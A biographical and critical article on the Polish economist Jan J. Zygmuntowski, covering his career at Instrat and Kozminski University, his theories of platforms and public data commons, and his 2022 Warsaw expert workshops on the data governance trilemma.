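# Jan J. Zygmuntowski: career and research of a Polish economist of platforms, data and AI

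## Education, university posts and the Instrat years

Jan J. Zygmuntowski is a Polish economist who writes about digital platforms, data and, through his work on data, artificial intelligence. He lectures at Kozminski University, a private business school in Warsaw. He also co-founded Instrat, a Warsaw policy think tank, and co-chairs the Polish Economics Network (Polska Sieć Ekonomii), an association of economists. Since 2020 he has helped run CoopTech Hub, a Polish centre for cooperative technology. He published a book on platforms, *Kapitalizm sieci* ("Network capitalism"), the same year.

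He has used two surnames. He published most of his research as *Jan J. Zygmuntowski*, the name on his 2022 MyData conference profile. His 2026 speaker page for the European Economic Congress is under *Jan Oleszczuk-Zygmuntowski*, and some later work uses this longer name without the hyphen. Both pages list him as co-chair of the Polish Economics Network and programme director of CoopTech Hub. His public profiles give no reason for the change. The change did not happen all at once, since Instrat lists a 2023 report under the shorter name.

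Three terms recur throughout his career. A digital platform is an online service that connects separate groups of users, such as drivers and passengers, and sets the terms on which they deal with each other. Data governance means the rules and power relations that determine who controls data, who may use it and who gains from it. A platform cooperative is a digital platform that its workers or users own and govern.

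### The Warsaw School of Economics and the Polish Development Fund

Zygmuntowski graduated from the Warsaw School of Economics (SGH). His Kozminski University staff page, *MA Jan Zygmuntowski*, gives neither the year nor the subject of the degree. In 2017 he and K. Kozłowski edited a volume for the SGH press on new technologies and social and economic change. His own chapter dealt with the sharing economy, the trade in rides, rooms and small jobs that platforms arrange between strangers.

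Then, or perhaps at the same time, he worked at the Polish Development Fund, a state-owned group that finances companies and public investment. According to a biography on platform.coop, a website of the international movement for platform cooperatives, he coordinated innovation programmes that were part of the state's industrial strategy. The biography doesn't include dates, the names of the programmes or his level of seniority. The job put him in the part of the Polish government that tries to steer investment rather than only regulate it, and in his later writing on data he calls for public bodies to take a similarly active role.

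### Instrat

According to his profiles, he chaired Instrat's board from 2015 to 2020. Compabase's *Fundacja Instrat*, an entry in a company database, gives 25 May 2016 as the foundation's registration date. A Polish foundation becomes a legal person only when it enters the court register, so the 2015 date probably includes a period when the founders worked together before registration. A gap of a few months to a year is fairly common in small organisations.

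Zygmuntowski founded Instrat with Michał Hetmański. According to the Grantham Research Institute, a climate research centre at the London School of Economics, Hetmański studied finance and accounting at SGH, then economics in Cologne and St. Gallen, and is now Instrat's chief executive. He works on energy and climate policy, coal mining, power market modelling and open data. Both men attended SGH, but Hetmański works mainly on energy and Zygmuntowski on the digital economy. The public profiles list no third founder.

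Instrat is a research organisation that tries to influence policy by publishing data. In its report on 2022, Instrat (2024) describes its aim as a fair, green and digital economy and lists four fields that it has developed since 2016: energy and climate, the "just transition" (help for workers and regions that depend on coal), sustainable finance, and the digital economy. It grew from 18 to 25 employees during 2022 and had a budget of 2.12 million złoty. The philanthropic money came from the European Climate Foundation, Climate Action Europe and Subak, all climate organisations. Public money came from, among others, the Małopolska regional government, the World Bank, a German development agency and the Polish government's digital department. These figures date from two years after Zygmuntowski gave up the chair, so they don't describe the organisation as he ran it. They do show that Instrat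 focused on energy and climate, since three of its four fields concern these or the money behind them.

Energy had been prominent in Instrat's work from early on. *Ostrołęka C* belongs to a series of three Instrat studies on a planned 1,000-megawatt coal-fired power station, the first of which examined whether the plant could pay for itself. The think tank also wrote a policy paper for COP24, the United Nations climate conference that Poland hosted in December 2018. Zygmuntowski took part in the energy work. In 2019, he, Hetmański, J. Rycerz and K. Szwarc published an article in a Polish power-industry journal that set out to develop the concept of solidarity between generations in the energy transition for Poland. In that transition, people alive now pay for closing mines and building new capacity, while the benefit of a stabler climate goes largely to people who are young or not yet born.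 Delay shifts the costs to those younger and future generations. Instrat's own publication list includes an item with the article's subtitle, so the journal version probably grew out of work for the think tank.

Instrat's energy work overlapped with its data work. Its website energy.instrat.pl publishes hourly figures from the Polish power system, market prices and mining statistics. The think tank counts this as raising the standard of data governance, because the site presents public figures in a more usable form than the bodies that produce them. Between May and December 2022 the site had about 9,300 unique users. It gave Zygmuntowski an example from his own think tank to support the argument that data is worth more when many people can use it.

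Zygmuntowski's own field was the digital one. Digital Cultures' *Jan Zygmuntowski*, a speaker profile that must date from around 2020, since it credits him with the book and still has him in the chair, adds that he led Instrat's research programme on the digital economy. The output consisted mostly of short papers with recommendations for governments and companies. One of them reached well beyond technology: Grzebalska, Kuźnicki and Zygmuntowski (2020), in *Civic protection*, wrote about education for civic resilience, a society's capacity to cope with emergencies through the skills of its ordinary members. Instrat's page on him also lists:

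- a primer on platform cooperatives, with advice for different groups of readers;
- recommendations, drawn up with people from the digital industry, on building technology that users can trust without fear of surveillance;
- a report on a new trend in technology start-ups, addressed to European policymakers;
- a reply to the Polish digital ministry's consultation on "Shaping Europe's Digital Future", the European Commission's plan for digital policy.

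In the spring of 2020, Zygmuntowski's last year as chair, the think tank began running a coalition as well as publishing papers. A notice on Instrat's *4B PLN in one month* page describes the coalition, the Polish Digital Sovereignty Charter, as a group of experts who set out to write a package of rules. Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state or society to control the digital systems and data it depends on. Instrat established and coordinated the coalition, according to its *Resilient and renewable* page. Zygmuntowski was probably involved, since the subject clearly fell within the programme he led, but neither page describes his role.

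He kept his ties to Instrat after leaving the chair. Instrat's page lists him as secretary of its programme council, and in 2023 he, M. Musidłowska and A. Padiasek contributed chapters on digital sovereignty and data governance to a report on the digitisation of health care, which Instrat prepared for the Warsaw chamber of physicians. Between his departure as chair and that report, Instrat's digital programme ran a series of workshops on sharing data, which gave him the opportunity for his only known empirical study.

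One paper from 2020 fits none of Instrat's four fields. Zygmuntowski wrote *European Job Guarantee*, subtitled "Targeting the Triple Crises Facing Post-COVID Europe", with K. Zach and K. Hejduk and posted it on SSRN, a repository where economists share papers before journal review. Under a job guarantee, the state offers paid work to anyone who wants it and cannot find it elsewhere. Supporters value it mainly as a stabiliser, because the state employs more people in a slump, when private firms shed workers, and fewer when those firms hire again. Sceptics doubt that public bodies can find useful tasks for large numbers of people at short notice, and they worry about the cost. It is also harder to settle who would fund a European version and employ the workers, because national governments run most labour policy and the European Union's budget is only about one per cent of its members' income.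 The paper shows that Zygmuntowski's research extended beyond technology to employment, even in the year of his book on platforms.

### Kozminski University and the doctorate

Zygmuntowski was teaching at Kozminski University by about 2020, while he still chaired Instrat. His author page at *Internet Policy Review*, which published him in 2021, lists him as a lecturer in the department of Management in Networked and Digital Societies, with research interests in the political economy of new technologies, data governance and digital sovereignty. By 2022 he also coordinated a programme called Management and AI in Digital Society, the first item in his curriculum vitae to mention AI by name. Platform.coop lists his research topics at Kozminski as data governance, digital sovereignty and the public interest, and does not list AI separately.

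Zygmuntowski held several fellowships in these years. One was with G20 Global Solutions, which brings researchers together around the agenda of the G20 governments. Instrat also calls him a "British Council and Møller Institute FLC Fellow", which indicates a single award, most likely from the British Council's Future Leaders Connect, a scheme for young people interested in policy that the Møller Institute in Cambridge helped to teach. Later profiles name the two institutions as if he had held a fellowship at each. MyData also lists a fellowship from the Open Future Foundation, which works on open access to knowledge and data.

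Zygmuntowski probably has a doctorate, although the sources conflict. Sektor 3.0's *dr Jan Oleszczuk-Zygmuntowski*, a profile from a Polish programme on technology for non-profit organisations, was online in May 2026 and lists a PhD in management and quality sciences, with a specialisation in the digital economy and data governance. His staff page at Kozminski still listed him as a PhD candidate a month later, but the newest publication on it dates from 2022 and nobody seems to have revised the text since. An outdated staff page is more likely than a false claim to a doctorate that his audience could check. He would have received the degree between 2022, when MyData still listed him as a candidate, and the spring of 2026.

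The profiles do not give the awarding institution, the thesis title, the supervisor or the date of the defence. Kozminski is the obvious candidate for the institution, since it has awarded doctorates in management since 1998 and "management and quality" is the official Polish name of the discipline. If he did take the degree there, the likely date depends on which programme he entered. The university opened a new doctoral school in 2019 to replace all its earlier programmes. Kozminski University's *Self-Assessment Report on the Quality of Education in the Doctoral School* (2025) counts 54 people who had entered the school, 17 who had been struck off and none who had finished by 18 December 2024. He could therefore hardly have received a doctorate through the new school before 2025, but he could have received one sooner through an older programme.

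A Kozminski doctorate would also have left public records. For another candidate's defence, the university announced the thesis title, the supervisor and three reviewers, published a summary and the reviews in its public bulletin, and kept the thesis in its library for anyone to consult (Akademia Leona Koźmińskiego, 2025). The same documents for Zygmuntowski would settle the details that are still open.

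Zygmuntowski's doctorate at Kozminski is in management, which the doctoral school treats as a separate discipline from economics and finance. He consistently presents himself as an economist, and his SGH degree and co-chairmanship of an economists' association give him good grounds to. But management suits his work, because questions about who should run a pool of data, and under what rules, are closer to the study of organisations than to most of what academic economists do.

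### Advisory work and the reliability of the profiles

According to his staff page, Zygmuntowski "advises numerous public, municipal and social institutions in Poland and the European Union". The page names none of them, and the other profiles do not link him to any particular expert group. The Warsaw physicians' chamber comes closest to being an identifiable client, but it commissioned its report from Instrat, not from him personally. MyData calls him a "DigitalEU Ambassador", a title that comes from the European Commission's publicity for its digital policy, though it sounds like an official post. The claim about advice could still be true, since cities and ministries often consult academics without announcing it, but readers cannot judge how much he advised, whom, or with what effect.

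The same caution applies to the biographical pages as a group. Several of them share whole sentences, including the remark that he "gained experience" at the Polish Development Fund and the mention of a prize nomination for his book. Conference organisers and journals normally print what a speaker or author sends them, so the pages almost certainly go back to one text he wrote himself, and their agreement counts as a single source. The differences between them mostly reflect when he last revised the text and how he chose to phrase things.

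| Profile | Date | Role at Instrat | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Cultures | about 2020 | chairman of the board | not mentioned |
| Internet Policy Review | undated | president | candidate |
| platform.coop | undated | co-founder, chairman 2015–2020 | candidate |
| MyData | 2022 | founder, chairman 2015–2020 | candidate |
| Kozminski University | online in June 2026 | co-founder, chairman 2015–2020 | candidate |
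| Sektor 3.0 | online in May 2026 | founder, chairman 2015–2020 | PhD |

"Co-founder" is more accurate, since Hetmański also calls himself one and nobody disputes his part. "Founder" isn't necessarily a boast, because either of two founders can be called that, but a reader who sees only the Sektor 3.0 page would assume that Zygmuntowski started Instrat alone. The journal that published his article in 2021 describes him as president, although four other profiles all give the same earlier year for the end of his term. The journal's description was probably out of date. He may have filled in the form when he submitted the manuscript, or copied an older biography. However, the four profiles are not independent of one another, and Instrat's own pages don't give dates for his term.

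## From platforms to data and AI: his theoretical writing

Zygmuntowski's research started with companies such as Uber. His 2017 chapter for the SGH volume examined such platforms from the standpoint of the public interest. A year later he cited the chapter to support the point that Uber avoided the rules that bind taxi companies by calling itself a technology firm, even though it fixed fares and drivers' pay, handled the payments and ran the ratings.

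A government could deal with that by enforcing the law it already has. In *Commoning in the Digital Era*, Zygmuntowski (2018) described a larger problem, taken from the theory of cognitive capitalism. According to this theory, investors now earn their best returns by controlling knowledge and information, and factories matter less. People create knowledge together in schools, laboratories and ordinary conversation, and investors pay for little of it. A company then turns part of that knowledge into something it can own, such as a patent or a closed database, and charges for access. But new knowledge depends on old knowledge, so the restrictions that bring in the profit also hold back the creation of more.

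He drew on the commons theorist Michel Bauwens to describe a further advantage of large platforms. They don't need to own any knowledge, because they own the place where people exchange it. Every new user makes that place more useful to the others, so the market tends towards one or two winners, which can charge rent. Users also give the platforms their time and data. In 2018 data was still a minor theme in his work, something that platforms collected along the way.

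As a remedy, he proposed the platform cooperative, which would copy the platforms' technology but have different owners. He acknowledged that a cooperative owned only by its workers could use a dominant position to overcharge everyone else, so he preferred one with separate classes of shares for workers, users and local residents. He also reported the sociologist Juliet Schor's finding that volunteer-run platforms with cooperative features still excluded people by class, race and gender.

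He was less careful about the economics. He overstated the agreement among economists when he wrote that most of them consider worker cooperatives generally more efficient than shareholder companies. His own account of network effects also implies that a new platform is at a disadvantage, however fair its ownership. He argued that a taxi cooperative can still win one city at a time, because a passenger in Gdańsk doesn't care how many drivers there are in Kraków. For social networks, which have no such local markets, he would rather press the existing companies to change than build a second Facebook.

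### *Kapitalizm sieci* and the Facebook ruling

Data became central to Zygmuntowski's theoretical writing in 2020 with the book *Kapitalizm sieci*. Kozminski University lists it as a nominee for Economicus 2020, a Polish prize for books on economics. *Ideologia, ekonomia, infrastruktura*, a review by Owczarek (2020) in a Polish journal of science studies, describes the book's seven chapters. The first covers the growing importance of intangible investment, and the next three examine how platforms work, how they fence off data and what their surveillance does to society. The last three discuss change, first through resistance, including by the industry's own technical staff, and then through policy, ending with a new look at economic planning.

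The argument builds on the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who called land, labour and money fictitious commodities because people trade them as if they had been made for sale. Zygmuntowski adds information to the list because one person's use of it leaves it intact for others, each piece is unique, and people often create it outside any market with no thought of selling it. He compares the platforms to the landlords who enclosed common land as feudalism gave way to capitalism. Owczarek shares the book's Marxist starting point and likes its proposals because they go beyond bans and aim to build something. His only complaint is that a book of two hundred pages has no bibliography or index. The review is a good guide to the book's contents, but it is weak evidence that the economics is sound.

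In the same year Zygmuntowski applied the idea to a court case. In November 2018 the Italian antitrust authority had fined Facebook 10 million euros, half for failing to tell users clearly that it used their data commercially and half for passing data to other companies by default. Facebook appealed, arguing in part that its service was free. In January 2020 an administrative court in Rome rejected that argument, upheld the first half of the fine and cancelled the second.

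Zygmuntowski and Wawrzyniak (2020), in *Ekonomiczna wartość danych a ochrona użytkowników-konsumentów na cyfrowych platformach* ("The economic value of data and the protection of users as consumers on digital platforms"), welcomed the ruling and offered a theory of where the value of data comes from. In their theory, people spend attention when they read, click and react, and this "information labour" produces data. They argued that someone who lets a platform process personal data is performing a non-monetary service for it, so consumer law applies alongside privacy law. They denied that data is a commodity or a means of payment. The distinction has some legal use, because a user who provides a service can keep rights over the data, such as the right to have it erased, whereas a seller gives up the goods.

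Zygmuntowski and Wawrzyniak nonetheless called the user the owner of the data and wanted to trace a platform's revenue back to each user's data. This would be very difficult when a company earns its money from patterns across millions of people. Individual ownership is also hard to reconcile with the book, which treats information as a common good. Within a year, Zygmuntowski had dropped individual ownership as a basis for policy.

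### The 2021 case for public data commons

His most developed theoretical work is *Embedding European values in data governance* (2021), an article written with two lawyers, Laura Zoboli of the University of Warsaw and Paul Nemitz of the European Commission's justice department. They asked which way of governing data would protect European rights and also get more data shared. They began with the case of the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals that gave DeepMind, Google's AI company, details of 1.6 million patients without adequate safeguards. They speculated that Google bought DeepMind partly to gain access to such records, but this is unlikely because the purchase came in 2014, a year before the hospital agreement.

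They took four models of data governance from earlier work by Marina Micheli and colleagues, renamed two of them, and sorted all four by who controls the data and who gets the value.

| | Individuals control data, through rights | Institutions control data, through trust |
|---|---|---|
| Value goes to private parties, for growth | Personal data sovereignty | Data collaboratives |
| Value goes to the public, for welfare | Data cooperatives | Public data commons |

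The four models would handle hospital records differently. Under personal data sovereignty, each kidney patient keeps a record in an app and decides whether to sell a drug company access to it. In a data collaborative, the hospital and the company sign a contract to pool their data, and patients have to trust both institutions to keep to it. The Royal Free's agreement with DeepMind was closest to this model. In a data cooperative, patients voluntarily pool their records and decide together which research to support. In a public data commons, a public body looks after the records of many hospitals and admits researchers and companies on published conditions, which might include returning part of any profit to the health service.

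The cooperatives fit the table badly. Zygmuntowski and colleagues define them as pools that people join for mutual benefit, which isn't the same as public benefit. A cooperative with a board and voting rules is also an institution. But the table suits the argument, because the two criticisms that follow rule out one column and one row, leaving only public data commons.

The first criticism, of data as a commodity, counts against the column of individual control. Data records something about a person, a machine or a place, and has no existence apart from them. A market treats it as a separate object, which hides the people and conditions that produced it. A model by Daron Acemoglu and other economists adds an economic argument. If one patient sells a genetic profile, the buyer also learns something about the patient's relatives and has less reason to pay them for theirs. Prices fall and people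 share too much. In the model, a mediator improves the outcome. This is the strongest part of the case against leaving each person to bargain alone, but it doesn't rule out trade in data, since a mediator could equally run a regulated market.

Their second criticism is that the public interest is neglected, which rules out the row of private value. Companies hold data that would help a city plan its transport or a ministry track an epidemic, and they usually have no duty to share it. European law already allows a public interest to outweigh data protection if a parliament legislates for it and the measure is necessary and proportionate. France went further in 2016 and required some private companies to open data of public interest. The three authors wanted more measures like this. They criticised the Commission's proposed Data Governance Act for relying on competition between private intermediaries,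 even though Nemitz worked for the Commission at the time.

They define a public data commons as a trusted data-sharing space that public bodies help to look after in the public interest. In their sketch of how one might run, researchers would send their algorithms to the data, so the records would stay where they are stored. Licences would return part of the gains to the public. Users who broke the rules would face rising fines and finally exclusion.

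The obvious worry is that the state would know too much. Zygmuntowski and colleagues accept that a public body can become the dominant player and bend the rules in its own favour, and they rely on shared decision-making to prevent this. Their design draws on five of the eight principles that the political economist Elinor Ostrom found in long-lived commons. It leaves out nested layers of organisation and the two principles that a patient in conflict with a health ministry would need most: low-cost ways of settling disputes and the right of users to organise without government interference.

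### Can anyone use up data?

Ostrom also supplied the article's central concept. Her common-pool resources, such as fisheries and groundwater, are defined by two properties: it is hard to keep people out, and whatever one person takes is gone for everyone else. Economists call the second property subtractability. In a fishery, it gives each fisher a reason to catch more than the stock can sustain, and Ostrom studied how users prevent this through rules.

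Data seems to fit neither half of the definition. A hospital can copy a record for a thousand researchers and still have it, and companies routinely keep outsiders away from their databases. The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova raised the first objection, writing that "enjoyment" of data "does not lead to its deterioration or depletion". Zygmuntowski and colleagues replied that she had overlooked the effects of misuse. Misuse harms people's rights and makes them lose trust in digital systems and, as Zygmuntowski later spelled out, reluctant to share data even for good purposes. Heavy use by a dominant company also lets it capture the market and most of the gains.

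The point about trust comes closest to justifying the category. A scandal at one hospital can lead patients elsewhere to withdraw their records, so one user's conduct does reduce what others can get later. But the scarce resource is the public's willingness to supply data, which only misuse reduces. Careful research does not use it up, whereas even careful fishing removes fish. Limiting how much data is used, as fisheries limit the catch, would therefore achieve little, while controlling what the data is used for would achieve a lot.

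The argument about market capture is weaker. Any useful input gives an advantage to whoever exploits it best, including published chemistry and free weather forecasts, which nobody calls common-pool resources. The three authors partly concede this when they write that using data isn't rival in itself but contributes to rivalry "in a capitalist economy". On that account, subtractability depends on the economy around data, yet elsewhere in the article they insist that data is a common-pool resource by its nature. Zygmuntowski had also argued the reverse a year earlier, when he counted the non-rival use of information among the reasons for calling it a fictitious commodity.

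So the reply redefines the category more than it defends it. Most of the policy is still justified, because harm to third parties and the public's need for privately held data are sufficient reasons for public rules. The claim that the nature of data determines one correct model is much harder to defend. Whether a public agency, a cooperative or a regulated market should govern a given set of records is then a political choice to make case by case.

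### The *Data Commons Primer*

Zygmuntowski himself relaxed the theory in 2022, during a fellowship on data commons at Open Future. In *Data Commons Primer*, Tarkowski and Zygmuntowski (2022) distinguished the view that data *are* commons, because of their properties, from the view that data *should be* commons, for the sake of justice. They wanted advocates to use both arguments and compared them to the wave and particle descriptions of light and matter in physics. The comparison overstates the need for both arguments, since physicists need both descriptions to account for experiments, but a person can reject the first claim about data and still rely fully on the second.

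They repeated that data had turned out to be subtractable. Ostrom's definition also requires that excluding people be difficult. On this point, they argued that exclusion is costly because it takes large investments in legal and technical barriers, and that society loses even more from the uses it forgoes. That is a good argument against restricting access to data, but it doesn't show that restricting access is difficult. They also added a better argument, from the legal scholar Brett Frischmann, that doesn't depend on data being depleted by use. Data resembles a road or a power grid in that many people can use it for many ends, and this alone is a reason to manage access for everyone's benefit.

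The design advice has three pillars, each with three elements:

- Stewarding access: a legal framework for sharing, an interface through which users request permission, and technology that protects privacy.
- Collective governance: a defined community, an institution it trusts, and democratic control.
- Public value: a social mission, licences that return gains to the community, and education that helps people make use of data.

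Tarkowski and Zygmuntowski acknowledge that the defined community is the hardest element. Someone must decide who belongs before the community can exercise democratic control. For the hospital records, the community could be the patients of one hospital, everyone in the country with kidney disease, or all taxpayers who fund the health service, and these groups would probably vote differently on whether to admit a drug company.

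The *Primer* also accepts a wider range of models than the 2021 article. It treats data cooperatives and public data commons as allies that can learn from each other, and counts even data collaboratives as a possible form of commons. Tarkowski and Zygmuntowski wanted rules made for data, so they did not start from Ostrom's design principles. They still called for state action, and predicted that without it such projects would fail or stay marginal.

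Because they argue for collective rights, they disagree with Shoshana Zuboff, whose book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* describes how companies turn human experience into predictions of behaviour. Zygmuntowski had used her work in the 2021 article. In 2022 he published a critical review of the book, "Surveil and Control", in the *International Journal of Action Research*, and in the *Primer* he and Tarkowski objected to her "right to sanctuary", a personal right to a space free from surveillance. In their view, it leaves each person to deal alone with a problem that arises between people. As a counter-example, they cited a lawsuit over the Royal Free records, brought on behalf of the patients as a group. The English High Court struck it out in 2023, largely because the patients' circumstances differed too much for a single claim. The ruling weakens their example but supports their broader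 complaint that the law handles shared harms badly.

That summer, Wawrzyniak, Musidłowska and Zygmuntowski (2022) set out the same ideas in *Unleashing the potential of data*, a report for the Polish Prime Minister's Chancellery. The report divided the subject into four practical problems: intermediaries for personal data, virtual shared repositories of non-personal data, public repositories of personal data, and the management of highly sensitive data. It matched the arrangement to the type of data, rather than applying the single model preferred in 2021.

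### Where AI comes in

Zygmuntowski's theoretical work first treated AI as something that companies make out of data. According to Owczarek, he argued in *Kapitalizm sieci* that society as a whole will benefit from AI only if it manages data jointly, openly and under public supervision. In 2021, he and colleagues proposed a more active role for the state. Public data commons would build the public sector's capacity to shape "socially beneficial AI", and a company might have to assess the likely effects of its algorithm before it got access to the data.

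How much influence this would give a government depends on whether developers need the data it holds. They need medical records for many health applications, but companies could train large language models mostly on text from the open web, without asking any public body for access.

By 2023 Zygmuntowski had taken up that problem. Writing about language models and image generators, he described a worsening conflict between artists and other creators and the large technology companies that extract their material, over copyright, compensation and who makes the decisions. This extends his argument about information labour from social media users, in the Facebook case, to novelists and illustrators. In his 2023 work he also developed the data governance trilemma, his model of competing goals for data.

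The dangers Zygmuntowski writes about are profiling, surveillance and the concentration of wealth, and he blames them on the companies and governments that control the technology. None of these works treats AI risk or alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) as a subject in its own right. Neither appears in the titles of the nine academic publications that Kozminski University lists for him up to 2022.

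## The 2022 workshops on how to build data commons

In workshops in Warsaw in April 2022, Zygmuntowski asked people who work with data what it would take to build a data commons. He published the results as sole author in *Data Governance in a Trilemma* (*Digital Society*, July 2023). The paper examines what different groups want from data governance and how to build data commons that improve it. Zygmuntowski answered the first question with a theoretical model and used the workshops to investigate the second.

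### The data governance trilemma

The model starts from the state, the market and civil society, three kinds of actor that political theorists have distinguished since Hegel. The state wants data to serve the public interest, companies want economic value from it, and civil society wants to protect fundamental rights, including privacy. Zygmuntowski places these three goals at the corners of a triangle. Each side stands for a concept that serves the goals at its two ends to the detriment of the third.

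Hospital records can illustrate all three sides. Data sovereignty, here meaning society's control over data, serves rights and the public interest but sacrifices economic value, as when a country keeps its records under public control and refuses to sell access. Data ownership gives individuals control and a chance to earn money but sacrifices the public interest. If patients sold or withheld their records individually, a health ministry might never assemble the full set it needs to track an epidemic. Data extractivism means companies and governments together take data and give little back. It can produce revenue and public services, but it sacrifices fundamental rights. The Royal Free's agreement with DeepMind had some of these features.

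Zygmuntowski considers all three goals legitimate. Any real system of data governance is a point inside the triangle, and he thinks the present one is too close to economic value. A data commons would give a community a place to negotiate a different point for each type of data.

In a strict trilemma, any two of three goals are possible together, but never all three. In the best-known example from economics, a country can't combine a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and its own interest rates, because with the first two in place, its interest rates have to follow those abroad. Zygmuntowski offers no comparable mechanism. For the claim that pursuing one goal means moving away from another, he cites a 2022 book chapter that he co-wrote, and he later leaves open how far the goals conflict. Sometimes they clearly don't, as when patients who trust a hospital to protect their privacy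 are more willing to share their records, which helps both researchers and companies. The triangle, which he calls a heuristic, is useful for sorting policy proposals, but it doesn't show that anyone has to give up one of the goals.

Wawrzyniak and Musidłowska (2022) had already called data governance a trilemma in *Uwolnić potencjał danych* ("Unlocking the potential of data"), an Instrat report published in May 2022, more than a year before the article. Zygmuntowski provided expert support for the report.

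### How the workshops ran

The workshops were part of a research project that Instrat carried out for the Chancellery of the Prime Minister of Poland, which also hosted them. The European Regional Development Fund paid for the work. Zygmuntowski writes that he led the project as an Instrat expert, but the August 2022 report to the Chancellery by Wawrzyniak and colleagues lists Robert Kroplewski as project head. Kroplewski was a lawyer who represented the digital minister on information-society policy. Most likely he was in charge on the government's side and Zygmuntowski ran the research.

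Thirty-one experts took part, from central and local government, executive agencies, think tanks, data start-ups and universities. The workshops ran in two rounds of two days each. On the first day the experts heard presentations on data governance, new regulation and the various models, and worked in groups to analyse the barriers to data sharing. On the second day each expert ranked 21 "critical success factors" (the conditions that matter most for a project to work) by their importance for building data commons, giving 21 points to the top factor and 1 to the last.

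The organisers then showed everyone a summary of the poll. Experts explained their own rankings, commented on the totals, and ranked the same list again. This is a deliberative variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions more than once and see the group's answers in between. In a classic Delphi they stay anonymous, so nobody defers to a senior colleague. Here they were not anonymous, so that they could hear each other's reasons.

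Fifteen of the factors came from *Establishing and implementing data collaborations for public good* (Susha, 2020), a study of data collaboratives that address social problems. Zygmuntowski added six more from other research and his trilemma.

He wrote the article "in a personal capacity", outside the contract with the Chancellery. It may have formed part of his doctorate, since its topic matches the specialisation listed for his PhD and Polish law lets candidates submit a set of linked published articles as a thesis. But the article doesn't mention a thesis, so this is unconfirmed.

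### The results

The second poll produced this order:

| Rank | Factor | Category | On Susha's list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data quality | resource | yes |
| 2 | Trust in the institution | trust | yes |
| 3 | Protecting data and rights | goal | no |
| 4 | Legal duty to share data | resource | no |
| 5 | Acting in the public interest | goal | no |
| 6 | Monitoring and punishing misuse | organisational | no |
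| 7 | Technical interoperability | resource | yes |
| 8 | Participation of all stakeholders | trust | yes |
| 9 | Economic value proposition | goal | yes |
| 10 | Clear responsibilities | trust | yes |
| 11 | Shared understanding of aims | trust | yes |
| 12 | Matching data to problems | organisational | yes |
| 13 | Collective governance | organisational | no |
| 14 | Incentives for participants | organisational | yes |
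| 15 | Technical and analytical skills | resource | yes |
| 16 | Money and staff | resource | yes |
| 17 | Education and data ethics | trust | no |
| 18 | Business model | organisational | yes |
| 19 | Project leadership | resource | yes |
| 20 | Public pressure or support | trust | yes |
| 21 | Common terminology | organisational | yes |

The top two factors, data quality and institutional trust, both gained considerably in the discussion, while common terminology lost about half its score. Zygmuntowski suggests that people from different backgrounds arrived with different vocabularies and worried less about this once they had talked. That seems likely, but percentages make changes in low-scoring factors look larger than they are. A four-point drop from 8 halves a factor's score, while a four-point rise from 14 adds only 29 per cent.

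He also added up the points by category and concluded that resource factors were the most important, with 31 per cent, ahead of trust factors with 28 and organisational factors with 24. That leaves about 17 per cent for the three goals of the trilemma. Every expert gave out 231 points (21 + 20 + 19 and so on down to 1), an average of 11 per factor, so these shares depend partly on how many factors each category contains.

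| Category | Number of factors | Share of points | Points per expert | Average per factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | 6 | 31% | 72 | 11.9 |
| Trust | 6 | 28% | 65 | 10.8 |
| Organisational | 6 | 24% | 55 | 9.2 |
| Goals | 3 | about 17% | 39 | 13.1 |

The first three categories have six factors each, so their shares can be compared directly. The goals category has only three, but its average share per factor is higher than that of any other category. Rounding in the published shares could move this average by about one point in either direction, but the ranking also supports the result, since all three goals finished in the top nine. This finding supports Zygmuntowski's argument more strongly than his own summary does, because the experts cared more about what a data commons is for than about most of the practical conditions for running one.

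The resource category is also an odd mixture. It did well because of data quality, interoperability and a legal duty to share data, though most people would call that duty a policy. Skills, money, staff and leadership, which are what managers usually mean by resources, finished between 15th and 19th.

The experts' ranking of collective governance, however, gives little support to Zygmuntowski's conclusion that attempts to govern data will suffer from a lack of trust unless "we build data commons". In the article he defines data commons as any arrangement in which people govern data collectively as a shared resource, whereas in 2021 he had defined them by the nature of data. A data trust, in which trustees manage data for others, counts only if it includes collective governance. Yet the experts ranked collective governance 13th, even after it had gained support in the discussion. They ranked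 stakeholder participation eighth, so they did want people to be involved. But a conventional public agency with good data, strong privacy rules and real penalties for misuse could satisfy all of the top six factors.

The polls also showed no sign of the conflict between goals that the trilemma assumes. Economic value gained more than 10 per cent during the discussion, but the extra points came from other factors on the list, while rights and the public interest hardly changed. However, experts can value three goals highly and still find that they clash in practice, which a ranking exercise can't detect.

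### The comparison with Susha

Susha had started with 32 factors from earlier research. At an e-government conference in 2016, up to 17 researchers chose the ones that most influenced the process or outcome of a data collaborative, or that it would fail without. Their choices reduced the list to 15. Susha then compared the shorter list with two working partnerships. In one, the mobile operator Ncell gave anonymised call records of 12 million users to the Swedish non-profit Flowminder after the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, so that Flowminder could map where people had fled. In the other, Global Forest Watch combined satellite images with companies' supply-chain data to show which palm oil mills were likely to cause deforestation.

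Data quality ranked at or near the top of both polls, and Zygmuntowski rightly counts this as agreement. He also argues that trust, participation, rights and the public interest matter more for data commons than for data collaboratives. This is doubtful for trust, which at least half of Susha's panel considered critical and which proved important in both partnerships. The public interest was not among Susha's factors, probably because a data collaborative serves a public purpose by definition. The difference over rights is more convincing, since the Warsaw group ranked the protection of rights third, while the factor on standards, privacy and security in Susha's long list did not make the top 15.

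His article gives less attention to two larger differences. Incentives tied for first with data quality in Susha's poll but came 14th in Warsaw. Public pressure was critical in both of Susha's partnerships, but the Warsaw experts ranked it second from last. The two groups may have had different ways of obtaining data in mind. Ncell was free to refuse, and it hesitated when Flowminder first approached it, a week before the earthquake. Someone who needs a company's consent has to think about incentives and public pressure. The Warsaw experts ranked a legal duty to share data fourth, and if the law compels companies to share, persuading them matters much less.

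The partnerships Susha studied are another reason to be cautious about polls. Neither interviewee named data quality as critical, although both expert panels had rated it highly. According to Susha, this was because the two organisations already trusted the data they received. The case evidence is also thin, since Susha chose partnerships with good results and interviewed only one manager in each, both from the organisations receiving data. Still, the managers were describing existing projects, while the Warsaw experts had to imagine theirs.

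### How far the conclusions hold

Zygmuntowski acknowledges that the study's group was small, that its members may not have represented their fields or organisations, and that they voted before anyone had tried out a data commons. He calls the findings preliminary and leaves it to a separate study to test whether they apply to data commons already operating. The August 2022 report to the Chancellery proposed two pilots, one for industrial and agricultural data and one for health data, which would have been a natural place to start testing the findings.

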